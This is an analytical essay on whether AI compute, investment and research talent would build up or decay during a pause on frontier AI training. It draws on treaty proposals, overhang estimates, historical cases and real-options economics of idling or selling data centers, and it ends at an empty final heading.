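# Would chips, investment and talent for AI build up or waste away during a pause in frontier training?

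## What would be left after a pause, and how to count it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them by training, a long automated computation that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Running a copy of the finished model for users, called inference, takes far fewer processors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running one takes only a few. These processors are accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations. Analysts usually count computing power ("compute") in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Capacity means everything a developer would need to resume frontier training: accelerators, the data centers and electricity they require, the semiconductor factories (fabs) that make them, the investors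 who pay for them, and the researchers who know how to complete a large training run successfully.

A pause is a binding halt or cap on training AI models more capable than today's best, whether or not people keep using existing models. The idea has supporters inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Within days, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out concrete options.

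The inputs to AI could keep growing during a pause even if the models do not improve. This could create an overhang, the gap between the AI systems that exist and those that developers could quickly build with the resources at hand if the limit were lifted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute, so that a lab able to do a training run 100 times larger than any before has an overhang of two. The post also describes two simplified models of what follows a pause. In one, the underlying trend of progress keeps rising during the pause, and labs jump back up to it afterward. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays it by a year. The author thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. A jump also requires that the limit end suddenly or that somebody evade it. If governments raise the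 limit gradually, the gap can close gradually too.

A jump is worrying even if it only makes up for lost time, because it skips the months just before very dangerous systems arrive, which are probably the most useful ones for safety research and for governments. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast such a jump could be under Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China hold back software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about fivefold. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would then run 25 times faster than it would have before the deal, fitting a year of change into a couple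 of weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, fitting a year of change into a day.

The treaty model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, leads to the same concern. The economist Li Gan considers a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the agreement at the outset, but 5.74 months if it does so after both have paused for 24 months. Compute grows 16-fold during the pause, and research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research runs four times as fast for a given quality of AI model. Catch-up time falls only by about half because most of the follower's early progress, 81 percent in the calibration, comes from ideas that leak out of the leading country, and extra chips do not speed up the leak. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*,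 Gan (2026) derives a similar result for a single company. If the company waits a year, its compute quadruples, so it can retrace its planned research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

Both results depend on the assumption that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Without that growth, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink from one month of the pause to the next. The assumed rate looks high even for a world with no pause. The historical trend that Gan cites for it is for compute used in training runs, not compute installed in data centers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, doubling about every ten months. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave a similar rate, 2.2-fold, for OpenAI alone in late 2025, while noting that training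 runs could still grow fivefold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the stock as long as a lab can keep giving them a larger share of its chips.

### Four kinds of pause and the demand for chips

Whether anyone would go on buying chips depends in the first place on what the pause forbids.

The mildest design is a cap on large training runs that leaves inference unrestricted. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on the total operations in a computation from caps on the hardware a company may own and use. Only the hardware cap limits purchases directly. The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) halts training above a threshold and adds a global registry of chip supply, which records where chips go but does not itself limit their number. Under a training cap, a company could no longer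 do the work it built its largest clusters for, but it could still serve its customers and run any experiment below the limit. New chip orders would then depend on how much further today's models can spread. Reed's write-up of an August 2026 interview reports the guest's view that there is a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use current systems better. That is some reason to expect continued demand for chips, though using a model better does not always require more of them.

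A customers-only rule goes further. The AI Futures Project's first option would require a company to use all of its compute for inference for outside customers and to leave idle whatever they don't use. The project presents this as a stopgap that a government could impose with almost no preparation. The option doesn't limit new chips, and the project mentions compute supply only as a separate target that another policy might choose.

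Such a rule would still reduce orders, because it would create a glut of compute. In Gan's scenario for a single lab, half of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Under those assumed shares, the compute on offer to customers would rise 2.2-fold on the first day of a customers-only rule. Customers would absorb the surplus in about seven months if their demand doubled every six months, or in about fourteen if it doubled once a year. Until then, a company would have little commercial reason to order more.

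*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below the scale of some leading models of 2025, but people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fab to a declared data center, and production would stop wherever they could not do this, until they could. Other production could continue, though the treaty's governing council may also limit total yearly output, at a level that allows for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". Scher and colleagues considered a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case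 monitoring failed, but preferred to keep the benefits of further production. They concede that a country that broke the treaty could move quickly if the chips and supply chain still existed, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild them if they were gone.

Barnett, at the same institute, builds on that treaty but includes only the tracking. New chips may go only to monitored data centers, but their number is not capped. Control over chips can still allow enormous growth. Plan A, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, puts the supply of new chips under joint control and sends all chips to audited sites, and its compute still grows 100-fold in three years. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, so demand could rise before it falls.

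The harshest design is a shutdown of the data centers. None of these authors wants it for its own sake. The AI Futures Project says that if an international pause came without preparation, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its processors for a time. The passage has no rule about new processors. The treaty of Scher and colleagues requires hardware to be switched off, with inspectors confirming it, wherever the authorities cannot verify what it is doing. The treaty's production rules stay in force, so fabs could lawfully keep delivering chips that nobody may switch on. Barnett calls powering off a last resort because it destroys the income from inference. Without that income, the only reasons left to buy chips are a bet that the pause will end and a government's wish for a reserve.

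### The stock and the flow

One line of bookkeeping covers all of these cases:

**next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − yearly loss rate) + new production**

The stock is what exists at a given moment. It is better measured in H100-equivalents than in chips, because a new chip does more work than an old one. The loss rate is the share of the stock that breaks, wears out or is scrapped within a year. A chip that has been switched off is still part of the stock. Under the draft treaty, even a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

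Suppose the stock of AI computing power is 100 and would grow to 225 in a year without a pause, the rate in the AI 2027 forecast. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so assume that 25 percent of the stock is lost each year. Fabs must then deliver 150 to replace the losses and reach 225. If a pause cut production in half, to 75, it would be disastrous for chip makers, but the stock would still grow from 100 to 150. It stops growing only if production falls by five sixths, to 25. In general, if the stock has been growing by a fraction *g* each year and losing a fraction *d*, production equals (*g* + *d*) times the stock, and it can fall by *g*/(*g* + *d*) before growth stops. The faster the stock was growing before the pause, the further production can fall before growth stops, so a slump in orders is poor evidence that computing power is shrinking.

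At the lower level of production, the stock grows until losses, which rise with it, equal deliveries. This happens when the stock reaches production divided by the loss rate. With 75 units a year and a loss rate of 25 percent, that ceiling is 300, three times the stock on the day the pause began. With no production, the stock drops to 75 after one year and to 42 after three. In these terms, "replacement" in the treaty's limit on output is the loss rate times the stock, and "modest expansion" is slightly more.

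Assuming a constant loss rate probably overstates the losses at the start of a pause. In a stock that has just grown from 100 to 225, two thirds of the compute is less than a year old. If chips last about four years, few are due for retirement soon, so the losses come later and close together.

The same rule applies to fabs, power plants and researchers, each with its own loss rate, and some of these stocks feed others, as fabs add to the stock of chips. For that reason, Scher and colleagues' treaty presumes approval for chip transfers among members but requires the council's consensus for every transfer of chip-making equipment. Chips age within a few years, but the machines that make them can supply new ones for many years.

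### Three questions in one

People who ask whether capacity would build up or waste away may be asking one of three things: whether there would be more capacity at the end of the pause than at the beginning, whether capacity would stay on the path it would have followed without a pause, or whether the overhang would widen.

In the example with production cut in half, the stock of chips grows from 100 to 150, but it would have reached 225 on its former path. The overhang also widens, because the hardware for building a better model increases by half while the best model stays the same. Whether the change in the stock is described as decay or accumulation depends on whether 150 is compared with the 225 it would have reached or the 100 it started from.

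The overhang can widen even while the stock of chips shrinks, because better methods get more out of each chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year; Barnett gives a range of estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose production stops and the stock falls from 100 to 75 in a year, while methods improve threefold. The remaining chips can then do what 225 would have done at the start.

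That calculation assumes that research continues at full speed during the pause, but the designs also differ in how much research they allow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the scale of frontier training in 2025 might slow it. A customers-only rule lets researchers keep developing ideas but takes away the machines they would use to test them. The treaty drafters think the danger is serious enough to restrict the research itself. Under Plan A, companies may invent new techniques but must publish them, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a country breaking that deal could apply every forbidden technique almost immediately.

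Other factors make the overhang smaller than the number of chips suggests. AI Impacts observes that labs learn by iterating, so a run of 10^28 operations goes better if the lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Some improvements in method also appear only at larger scale, or help only there. Progress brings in revenue and investment, and helps a lab attract and keep researchers. A pause interrupts all of this. A lab that comes out of one with ten times the chips, but without the intermediate runs and with half its senior staff gone, might gain much less than it should from a run ten times larger.

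## The case for accumulation and the case for decay

In 2023, researchers, forecasters and activists who all thought AI dangerous debated online whether to pause it, and could not agree. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes the debate, including the argument for accumulation. According to that argument, AI improves because people find better methods and because computers get faster and cheaper. During a six-month pause, researchers would have fewer large models to test methods on, which would slow their search only slightly, and hardware would improve as fast as before. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the better hardware, so progress would come in one big jump instead of gradually over the six months.

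Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern it. The list also includes a pause that causes a recession and one that becomes a permanent ban. Bostrom presents these as separate dangers, and they could hardly all happen together, because a recession would cut the money for chips and under a permanent ban nobody could train on them.

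### What would keep capacity growing

The case for accumulation depends on hardware improving even when nobody is allowed to train a larger model. Nvidia's history gives this some support, since the company grew by selling graphics cards for video games. Chips also take years to design, so the next generations would already be in development when a pause began. Critics reply that chip makers decide what to develop and how much to produce based on what they expect customers to buy, and that AI developers are now among the largest customers. Both sides may be right, since designs close to completion would probably reach the market, but the generation after them would depend on what chip makers then expected to sell.

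During a pause, other uses would have to sustain demand for chips. Developers buy chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and robotics and many other fields have barely begun to use existing models. Both sides have cited chip shortages as evidence. Critics of the overhang argument took the 2023 shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back. Their opponents answered that even a bold manufacturer can't build a factory quickly. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, supports both readings. It reports that demand exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

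If chips were in short supply during a pause, some customers could drop out without reducing production, because others would be waiting to buy. This would protect the output of existing factories, but it would do little to support factories that companies had not yet decided to build.

Investors might wait for frontier training to resume. The longer people use existing models, the clearer the models' value becomes, and the more a company might spend on its first large run after the limit ends. A pause also stops the leaders from advancing, which gives companies behind them a reason to invest in catching up. Some rules could even encourage labs to buy compute. Gan notes that a lab restricted to using a fixed share of its compute for research could restore its speed by buying more, since the same share of a larger total is more compute. But while companies may hold their budgets for a year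 or two, it is hard to believe that they would keep raising them for ten years to prepare for a training run that the law forbids.

Governments might buy chips when companies would not. If states that expect a ban stockpile them beforehand, the prospect of a pause raises demand. A stockpile is more useful to an owner who can use it secretly, and Barnett describes two trends that would make secret use easier. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and advances in distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, would let people do large runs on small clusters that nobody tracks.

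However, newer chips soon outclass a stockpile. A state's early purchases may also replace later ones, so sales could slump once the ban began. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the draft treaty's rules for chip production, gives more weight to the risk that a country could join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

### Why every input might fall short

People who expect decay argue that during a pause, companies would spend less on chip development, factories, power, data centers and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Frontier AI needs all of these at once, so a shortage of any one can hold back progress. Plentiful chips would not produce a jump if power or researchers were scarce.

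Their opponents answer that students would choose other careers only if they expected a long pause, perhaps five years or more, and that existing commitments would keep chip research going for several years. The critics' argument also shows only that capacity would be lower than it would have been without a pause, not that it would fall below its level when the pause began. An overhang could therefore appear even if demand weakened as they predict.

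Progress in AI also makes further progress easier. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, describes several of these feedback loops. Better models attract money and staff and speed up research, and their users generate data. Frightening capabilities can also slow progress by turning governments and the public against AI, but AI Impacts judges that the loops favor progress on balance. A pause would only partly break them. Existing models would still earn money and help with research, but investors betting on better models would have less reason to invest.

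AI Impacts doubts that a lab could build up an overhang of ideas by putting its idle training staff to work on better methods, because researchers do not move easily between the two kinds of work.

Even a large overhang takes time to use up, because developers have to build bigger clusters, get them working and learn from each training run before starting the next. Many of the people who fear a jump also expect the last stretch before superintelligence to take a couple of years at most, with or without a pause. A pause would take much of that time from safety researchers only if developers used up the overhang within months. Critics think this unlikely. It would require AI systems that do most of the research themselves, as in Forethought's estimate, in which a year of change happens in a couple of weeks.

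### The 32,000-fold jump

One calculation from the online debate shows how large an overhang can look on paper. It assumes a three-year pause on the largest training runs. During the pause, Nvidia releases three generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, so a dollar buys 64 times as much computing. Methods improve at least as fast, adding another factor of 64. Each year, the largest companies also double what they will spend on a single run, adding a factor of 8. The first run after the pause would then be in effect about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it (64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768).

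The hardware factor is much too high. Nvidia has released a new generation of gaming cards about every two years, so three generations would take about six years. The fourfold gain comes from comparing one pair of cards at inference. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a dollar buys rises by about 30 percent a year, which gives a factor of 2.2 over three years. At that rate, a 64-fold gain would take about 16 years. CNAS describes chip costs as rising in 2026, so buyers may have done worse since Epoch AI's estimate. At Epoch AI's rate, the computing power a dollar buys would have risen by about 14 percent during the six-month pause debated in 2023.

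With 2.2 in place of 64, the total drops from about 32,000 to about 1,100. The factor for methods is easier to defend because it amounts to a fourfold gain each year, near the bottom of Barnett's range of estimates, though it assumes that research continues at full speed. The spending factor assumes that companies double their budget for a training run every year while they are not allowed to do the run. If budgets stay flat, the total falls to about 140, which is still an overhang of two orders of magnitude, mostly from better methods.

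A comparison with uninterrupted progress also shows that 32,000 is too high. Epoch AI thought in late 2025 that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year. Over three years, with the same 64-fold gain in methods, that would give 8,000-fold growth. The 32,000 figure therefore implies four times as much growth with a pause as without one, which is possible only if the pause speeds up some of the inputs.

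The measured trend also shows that the growth of compute depends heavily on spending. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.25-fold a year, as in the AI 2027 forecast, and a dollar buys 30 percent more each year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year to make up the difference. The 2023 argument assumed that a pause would not affect hardware progress. Better hardware for the same budget comes closest to being unaffected, but it contributes less to the growth than increased spending does.

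### What a year's wait does in Gan's model

Growing compute is central to the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where a lab's progress follows a simple rule:

**speed of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(share of compute used for research × total compute)**

At full speed, the lab uses half its compute for capability research and takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan then supposes that the lab waits a year at the start while its compute quadruples. If it then follows its original path using an eighth of its compute, it reaches every milestone exactly a year late and can use the rest for safety research or customers.

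A jump happens only if the lab goes back to using half. It then has four times the research compute it would have had at the same stage without the pause, and it starts at twice the speed. It finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays it by 5.2 months.

These results weaken if compute grows more slowly than Gan assumes. If it doubles once a year instead of twice, repeating the path takes a quarter of the lab's compute. If it doubles every two years, repeating the path takes 35 percent, and with no growth it takes the original half. The table below applies the same equations to a pause that slows the growth of compute, assuming growth returns to its old rate when the pause ends.

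| Compute after a one-year pause | Share needed to repeat the planned path | Final delay if the lab uses half for research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the starting level (Gan's assumption) | 12.5% | 5.2 months |
| 2.25 times (the AI 2027 forecast) | 22% | 7.8 months |
| 1.5 times (chip production cut in half) | 33% | 9.8 months |
| Unchanged | 50% | 12 months |
| 0.75 times (no new chips) | 67% | 13.7 months |

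If the stock grows by half, the lab makes up about two of the twelve months, so it progresses faster after the pause but hardly jumps ahead. If the stock shrinks, a year's pause delays the lab by more than a year. The model leaves out new methods that researchers find while the lab waits, which would shorten the delay in every row, and the practice that the lab misses, which would lengthen it.

In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause does not always raise the danger. Part of the danger comes from each month of operating a powerful AI system, and a lab that advances quickly spends fewer months at each level of capability. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent. But Gan assumes that each step forward carries the same risk no matter how fast the lab takes it, which people who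 worry about overhang doubt.

### The search for past overhangs

If pauses usually led to jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a 2023 search of several hundred graphs and summarizes the result as "No". The search was for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then a rapid return to the trend because some important input had kept improving. The graphs came from a Santa Fe Institute database of 135 entries, mostly on costs and output, and from 21 case studies of technological progress.

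Land speed records came closest to returning to their old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before progress stopped again, just short of the old trend.

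The graph for optical cables looks more like an overhang, but that pause had a technical cause, since engineers needed three changes at once to reach the next generation. In the United States, people drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make, even though industry in general improved during the 13 years of the ban.

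AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when it comes up for renewal, while the banned industry has lost money and influence. Even the brief moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 was followed by strict guidelines. Second, a ban dispels hype. Venture capital leaves quickly and may come back quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer to return. Third, an input to the banned technology may improve more slowly if that technology was a large part of the input's market.

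The last of these explains why the land speed record, the closest match the search found, is a poor guide to AI. Land speed cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers lost nothing when the record attempts stopped. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPUs. It therefore lacks the condition most favorable to an overhang, which the land speed record had.

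The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because few technologies go through an imposed pause that later ends. Several hundred graphs may contain only a handful of real tests. Critics also proposed navies between the world wars as a case the search had missed. The Washington treaty of 1922 largely stopped the building of battleships until its limits lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War and built more than a hundred carriers of all sizes by 1945.

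The war explains most of that growth, since a country at war spends far more on ships with or without a treaty. Tonnage figures suggest a leap for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. These figures are unreliable because they mix warships with supply vessels and ships in reserve. The case is still a warning about how a pause might end, because if states break the agreement out of rivalry, the same rivalry will lead them to fund a build-up.

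AI may also have different bottlenecks. A car would have to be redesigned to use a jet engine, whereas developers have often obtained a better model by running a familiar method on more chips. It is uncertain how far this can go. At one extreme described by AI Impacts, a lab can turn money efficiently into compute, and compute alone determines what the model can do. At the other, making a training run much larger than any before it barely improves the model.

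A pause on AI also may not last as other bans have. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarizes, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected progress in countries outside the agreement to force a hurried end to it. In Gan's treaty model, cooperation has a time limit even without outsiders, because growing compute shortens the time a cheating country needs to catch up. In one example, the two sides can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9. Accumulation would then help cause the sudden ending that turns an overhang into a jump. If chip purchases largely stopped instead, the pressure to end the pause would build more slowly, and the pause might last long enough for much of the capacity to disappear.

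## How owners decide to run, idle or sell capacity when the end date is unknown

Whether capacity survives a long pause depends largely on what its owners do with it. A company barred from training frontier models on its cluster can use the cluster for other work, switch it off or sell it. A chip maker with a half-built fab can finish it or stop. Owners would have to choose without knowing for certain when the pause would end, and some of these choices are expensive to undo.

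Economists study such choices as real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest in a physical asset later, or to idle, restart or sell it. Like an option on a share, it is usually worth more when the future is more uncertain, because the holder can use it only if doing so is worthwhile.

### Why it can pay to wait

Suppose that during a pause a company could build a data center for $100 million. The data center would be worth $180 million if the pause ends within a year and $60 million if it does not, and the two are equally likely. Its average value is $120 million, so building now gains $20 million on average. If the company instead waits a year and builds only if the pause has ended, it gains $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average, leaving interest aside. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $20 million, for instance in lost customers.

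This argument holds only if the spending is hard to reverse and waiting gives the company new information. A company that could resell the building at full price would lose nothing by starting at once. If everyone knew that the pause would last another ten years, the company would learn nothing about the end date by waiting a year.

The value of waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) worked out the best time to start an irreversible project when its benefits and cost both vary randomly. In their simulations, under ordinary assumptions, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

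The same reasoning supports keeping old equipment. Suppose an idle data center would fetch $50 million for its parts. As a going concern, it will be worth $90 million if the pause ends within the year and nothing if it doesn't. At even odds, that averages $45 million. An owner who spends $10 million on a year's upkeep can keep the data center if the pause ends and sell the parts if it doesn't. If the price of the parts holds up, this plan is worth $60 million on average, $10 million more than selling them now.

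Uncertainty slows both building and scrapping. In a pause, deliveries of new equipment could fall fast while owners kept most of what they had, so the stock would shrink mainly through wear.

### The band of inaction

In 1989, Avinash Dixit modeled the decisions to build and to close together. In his model, a firm can pay a cost *k* to build, then pays *w* each year in running costs and sells its output at a price *P* that changes randomly over time. For an AI data center, *P* might be the yearly rent on a unit of computing power. If the price never changed, the firm would build if *P* exceeded *w* plus the yearly interest on *k*, and close if *P* was below *w*.

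With a price that moves at random but has no trend, and an interest rate *r*, the model gives these values:

**firm outside the market = B × P^β**

**firm in the market = P/r − w/r + A × P^(−α)**

The term with *B* is the value of being able to enter later, and the term with *A* is the value of being able to leave. The exponents depend on the interest rate and on how much the price fluctuates. At the price where the firm should build, being in the market must be worth *k* more than being outside it. If closing costs nothing, the two values must be equal at the price where the firm should close. At each of these prices, the two value curves must also have the same slope, because otherwise the firm could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. These four conditions determine *A*, *B* and the two threshold prices.

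Suppose running costs are $1, the building cost is $4, the interest rate is 2.5 percent and the price's volatility is 10 percent a year. A firm that expected the price to stay constant would build at $1.10 and close at $1. With the uncertainty, it builds only when the price reaches $1.47 and closes only when it falls to $0.77. Between those two prices, firms neither enter nor leave the market.

Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. If a pause pushed the rent from $1.50 down to $0.90, building would stop but no data center would close. If the rent then recovered to $1.20, still nobody would build, although a new data center would more than cover its costs at that price. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses the theory to explain why real firms wait for prices well above long-run average cost before they invest, and why they absorb operating losses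 for long periods before they leave.

The theory fits some parts of AI capacity better than others. Fabs and power plants take years to build, so a company that waits for the pause to end before starting one may miss the best years of demand. If the company can also sell the finished plant or delay opening it, starting early may be the more flexible choice, and greater uncertainty can even encourage an early start. Research may respond in the opposite way. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research has unpredictable results. The firm may abandon a project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A lab could therefore give up a line of research long before it gave up its chips.

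### Mothballing

In Dixit's model, a firm is either in the market or out of it. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (Brennan and Schwartz, 1985), allows a mine to be temporarily closed, as well as open or abandoned. A temporarily closed mine earns nothing and needs upkeep, but the owner can pay to reopen it. At a gold mine, upkeep may include pumping water into the waste pond so that it doesn't dry out and release toxic dust.

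Several of the model's predictions carry over to data centers. If reopening is expensive, owners are slow to close and, once closed, slow to reopen. If the price of the product fluctuates more, it has to fall further before owners close and rise further before they reopen, so mines tend to stay open or closed for longer. Owners are also less inclined to close a mine if it is expensive to maintain while closed.

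However, the owner of a closed gold mine still has all the ore when the price recovers, whereas a cluster loses value every month that better chips are on sale, even if it is switched off. A data center's land, building and grid connection are more like the mine than the chips are, because they keep their value better, so an owner might sensibly mothball the site and sell the chips.

### An illustrative cluster

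The figures in this example are invented. A pause has left a company with a cluster that it could sell today for $400 million. If the pause ended today, the cluster would be worth $900 million because labs would want it for training. That value decays at 30 percent a year as the chips age. Idling the cluster costs $60 million a year, and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year. The pause ends at a constant rate of λ per year, so the expected wait is 1/λ years. If λ is 0.5, the expected wait is two years, and the pause has a 39 percent chance of ending within the first year.

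If the pause ends after *t* years, the cluster is then worth 900e^(−0.3t), and discounting multiplies this by e^(−0.1t). Averaging over all possible dates, and subtracting the cost of idling until then, gives the value of holding in millions of dollars:

**900λ/(λ + 0.4) − 60/(λ + 0.1)**

At λ = 0.5, holding is worth $500 million − $100 million = $400 million, the same as the resale price, so the owner does equally well by holding or selling. At λ = 1 (an expected wait of one year), holding is worth $588 million, so the owner holds. At λ = 0.25 (an expected wait of four years), it is worth $175 million, so the owner sells.

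The $60 million should include only costs that the owner could avoid by selling. If the company has signed a contract to pay for electricity even if it uses none, and cannot transfer the contract, it owes that money whether it sells or not, so the payment should not affect the decision.

The formula also assumes that an owner who holds must hold to the end. If the owner can instead sell at any time, at a resale price that also decays at 30 percent a year, the best plan at λ = 0.5 is to hold for about 16 months and then sell if the pause is still on. This plan is worth $415 million. With the option to sell later, holding for at least a short time is better than selling immediately whenever λ is above 0.44, meaning the expected wait is under about 27 months.

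The right to sell later is worth much more when the owner expects news. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, and negotiations will reveal which in six months. The average of the two holding values is $381 million, so by the formula the owner should sell now. But waiting for the negotiations and selling only if the news is bad is worth $473 million. A government that keeps hinting that a decision is near therefore gives owners a reason to keep their clusters.

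Income from inference has a similar effect. If the cluster earned just enough from customers to cover its costs, the $60 million would disappear and the owner would break even at λ = 0.32, an expected wait of just over three years. With a steady profit of $19 million a year, the owner would hold even when the expected wait is four years. The owner could earn this income under a cap that applied only to training, but not if data centers were shut down. These figures overstate the effect on the decision to sell, because other companies could earn the same income with the cluster and would offer more for it.

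### When everyone sells at once

The example doesn't explain why buyers would offer only $400 million for a cluster that, at λ = 1, is worth $588 million to anyone who can wait. Some may expect a longer pause, and others may not know how to run a large cluster. *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) gives a further reason. The companies that could make the best use of an asset are usually in the same industry as the seller, and whatever forced the seller to sell is probably hurting them too. They lack the cash to buy, so the asset sells for less than it is worth in its best use.

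*Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* (2021) argues that debt makes the discounts steeper, because when a firm's competitors have also borrowed heavily, more of them must sell the same kind of asset at the same time and fewer can buy. A pause would hit every frontier lab on the same day, which is close to the worst case in this theory.

The size of the discount depends on who else can use the asset. *Shuffling through the Bargain Bin*, a study of real estate owned by public companies, compares buildings that suit many kinds of buyer, such as offices, with specialized ones, such as a distribution center with an unusual layout. Distressed sellers took large discounts on the specialized buildings but not on the adaptable ones. Processors that can run existing models or scientific simulations should therefore hold their price better than hardware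 built for one giant training run.

Falling resale prices also limit selling. At λ = 0.25, holding the cluster is worth $175 million to its owner, so owners who do not need cash will stop selling once the resale price falls to that level. Owners with loans to repay may have to sell anyway.

A wave of forced sales would leave almost all existing chips intact, probably in the hands of companies or governments with the cash and patience to hold them, and perhaps spread over many sites. The main damage would be to the production of new chips, which could fall severely. Few customers will pay full price for new processors when nearly new ones are cheap, and lenders who have seen the collateral lose most of its value will lend less for the next cluster.

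### Gold mines that stayed shut

Mines are a good test of the theory because their openings and closings are definite, recorded events. In *When are real options exercised?* (1999 working paper, published in 2002), Moel and Tufano followed 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They searched news reports and company accounts to find when and why each mine closed, so that they could separate mines that had run out of ore or flooded from mines that had shut because gold was too cheap. They counted 86 of these economic closings and only 10 economic reopenings.

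The price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of usable mines that were closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. After the price fell again, the closed share reached about 20 percent by the end of 1997.

Moel and Tufano also estimated how the chance that a mine is open depends on its past, its costs and the gold price. An average mine that was open one year had a 91.5 percent chance of being open the next, compared with 16 percent for a mine that had closed. A gold price $10 higher raised these figures only to 92.8 and 18.3 percent. Open mines were also more likely to stay open when the gold price was more volatile, as the theory predicts. A firm that only compared expected income with expected costs each year would have no reason to respond to volatility.

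Some of this persistence might come from mines that their owners had abandoned. Owners in the United States have a motive to call such a mine "closed", since abandoning it can oblige them to clean up the site. When Moel and Tufano dropped 46 mines that still had ore but had produced nothing for at least two consecutive years, the results hardly changed. The model's forecasts were less impressive. It correctly predicted whether a mine would be open in 1997 in 91 percent of cases, against 72 percent for assuming nothing would change since 1996, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did predict 78 percent of the changes.

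The owner's finances also mattered, which the theory of a single mine does not account for. In one estimate, an open mine had a 65 percent chance of staying open if its owner had several mines and 37 percent if it was the owner's only one. Owners whose other mines had low costs were also slower to close. Shared processing plants probably don't explain this, because mines in the same state had no stronger influence than mines far away. Moel and Tufano suspect that profitable companies tolerate a loss in one place for longer. If AI companies do the same, a cloud company with other sources of profit would keep an idle cluster longer than a firm that only rents out AI chips would keep an identical one.

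The mine reopenings are the most useful part of the record for understanding a pause on AI. They suggest that a partial recovery in demand, or a partial lifting of the limit, would bring back few sites that had already closed. The comparison is imperfect because mine owners were always free to reopen, and because a sudden end to a pause would change a cluster's value far more than a price change of a few dollars an ounce changes a mine's.

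### The freeze and the rebound

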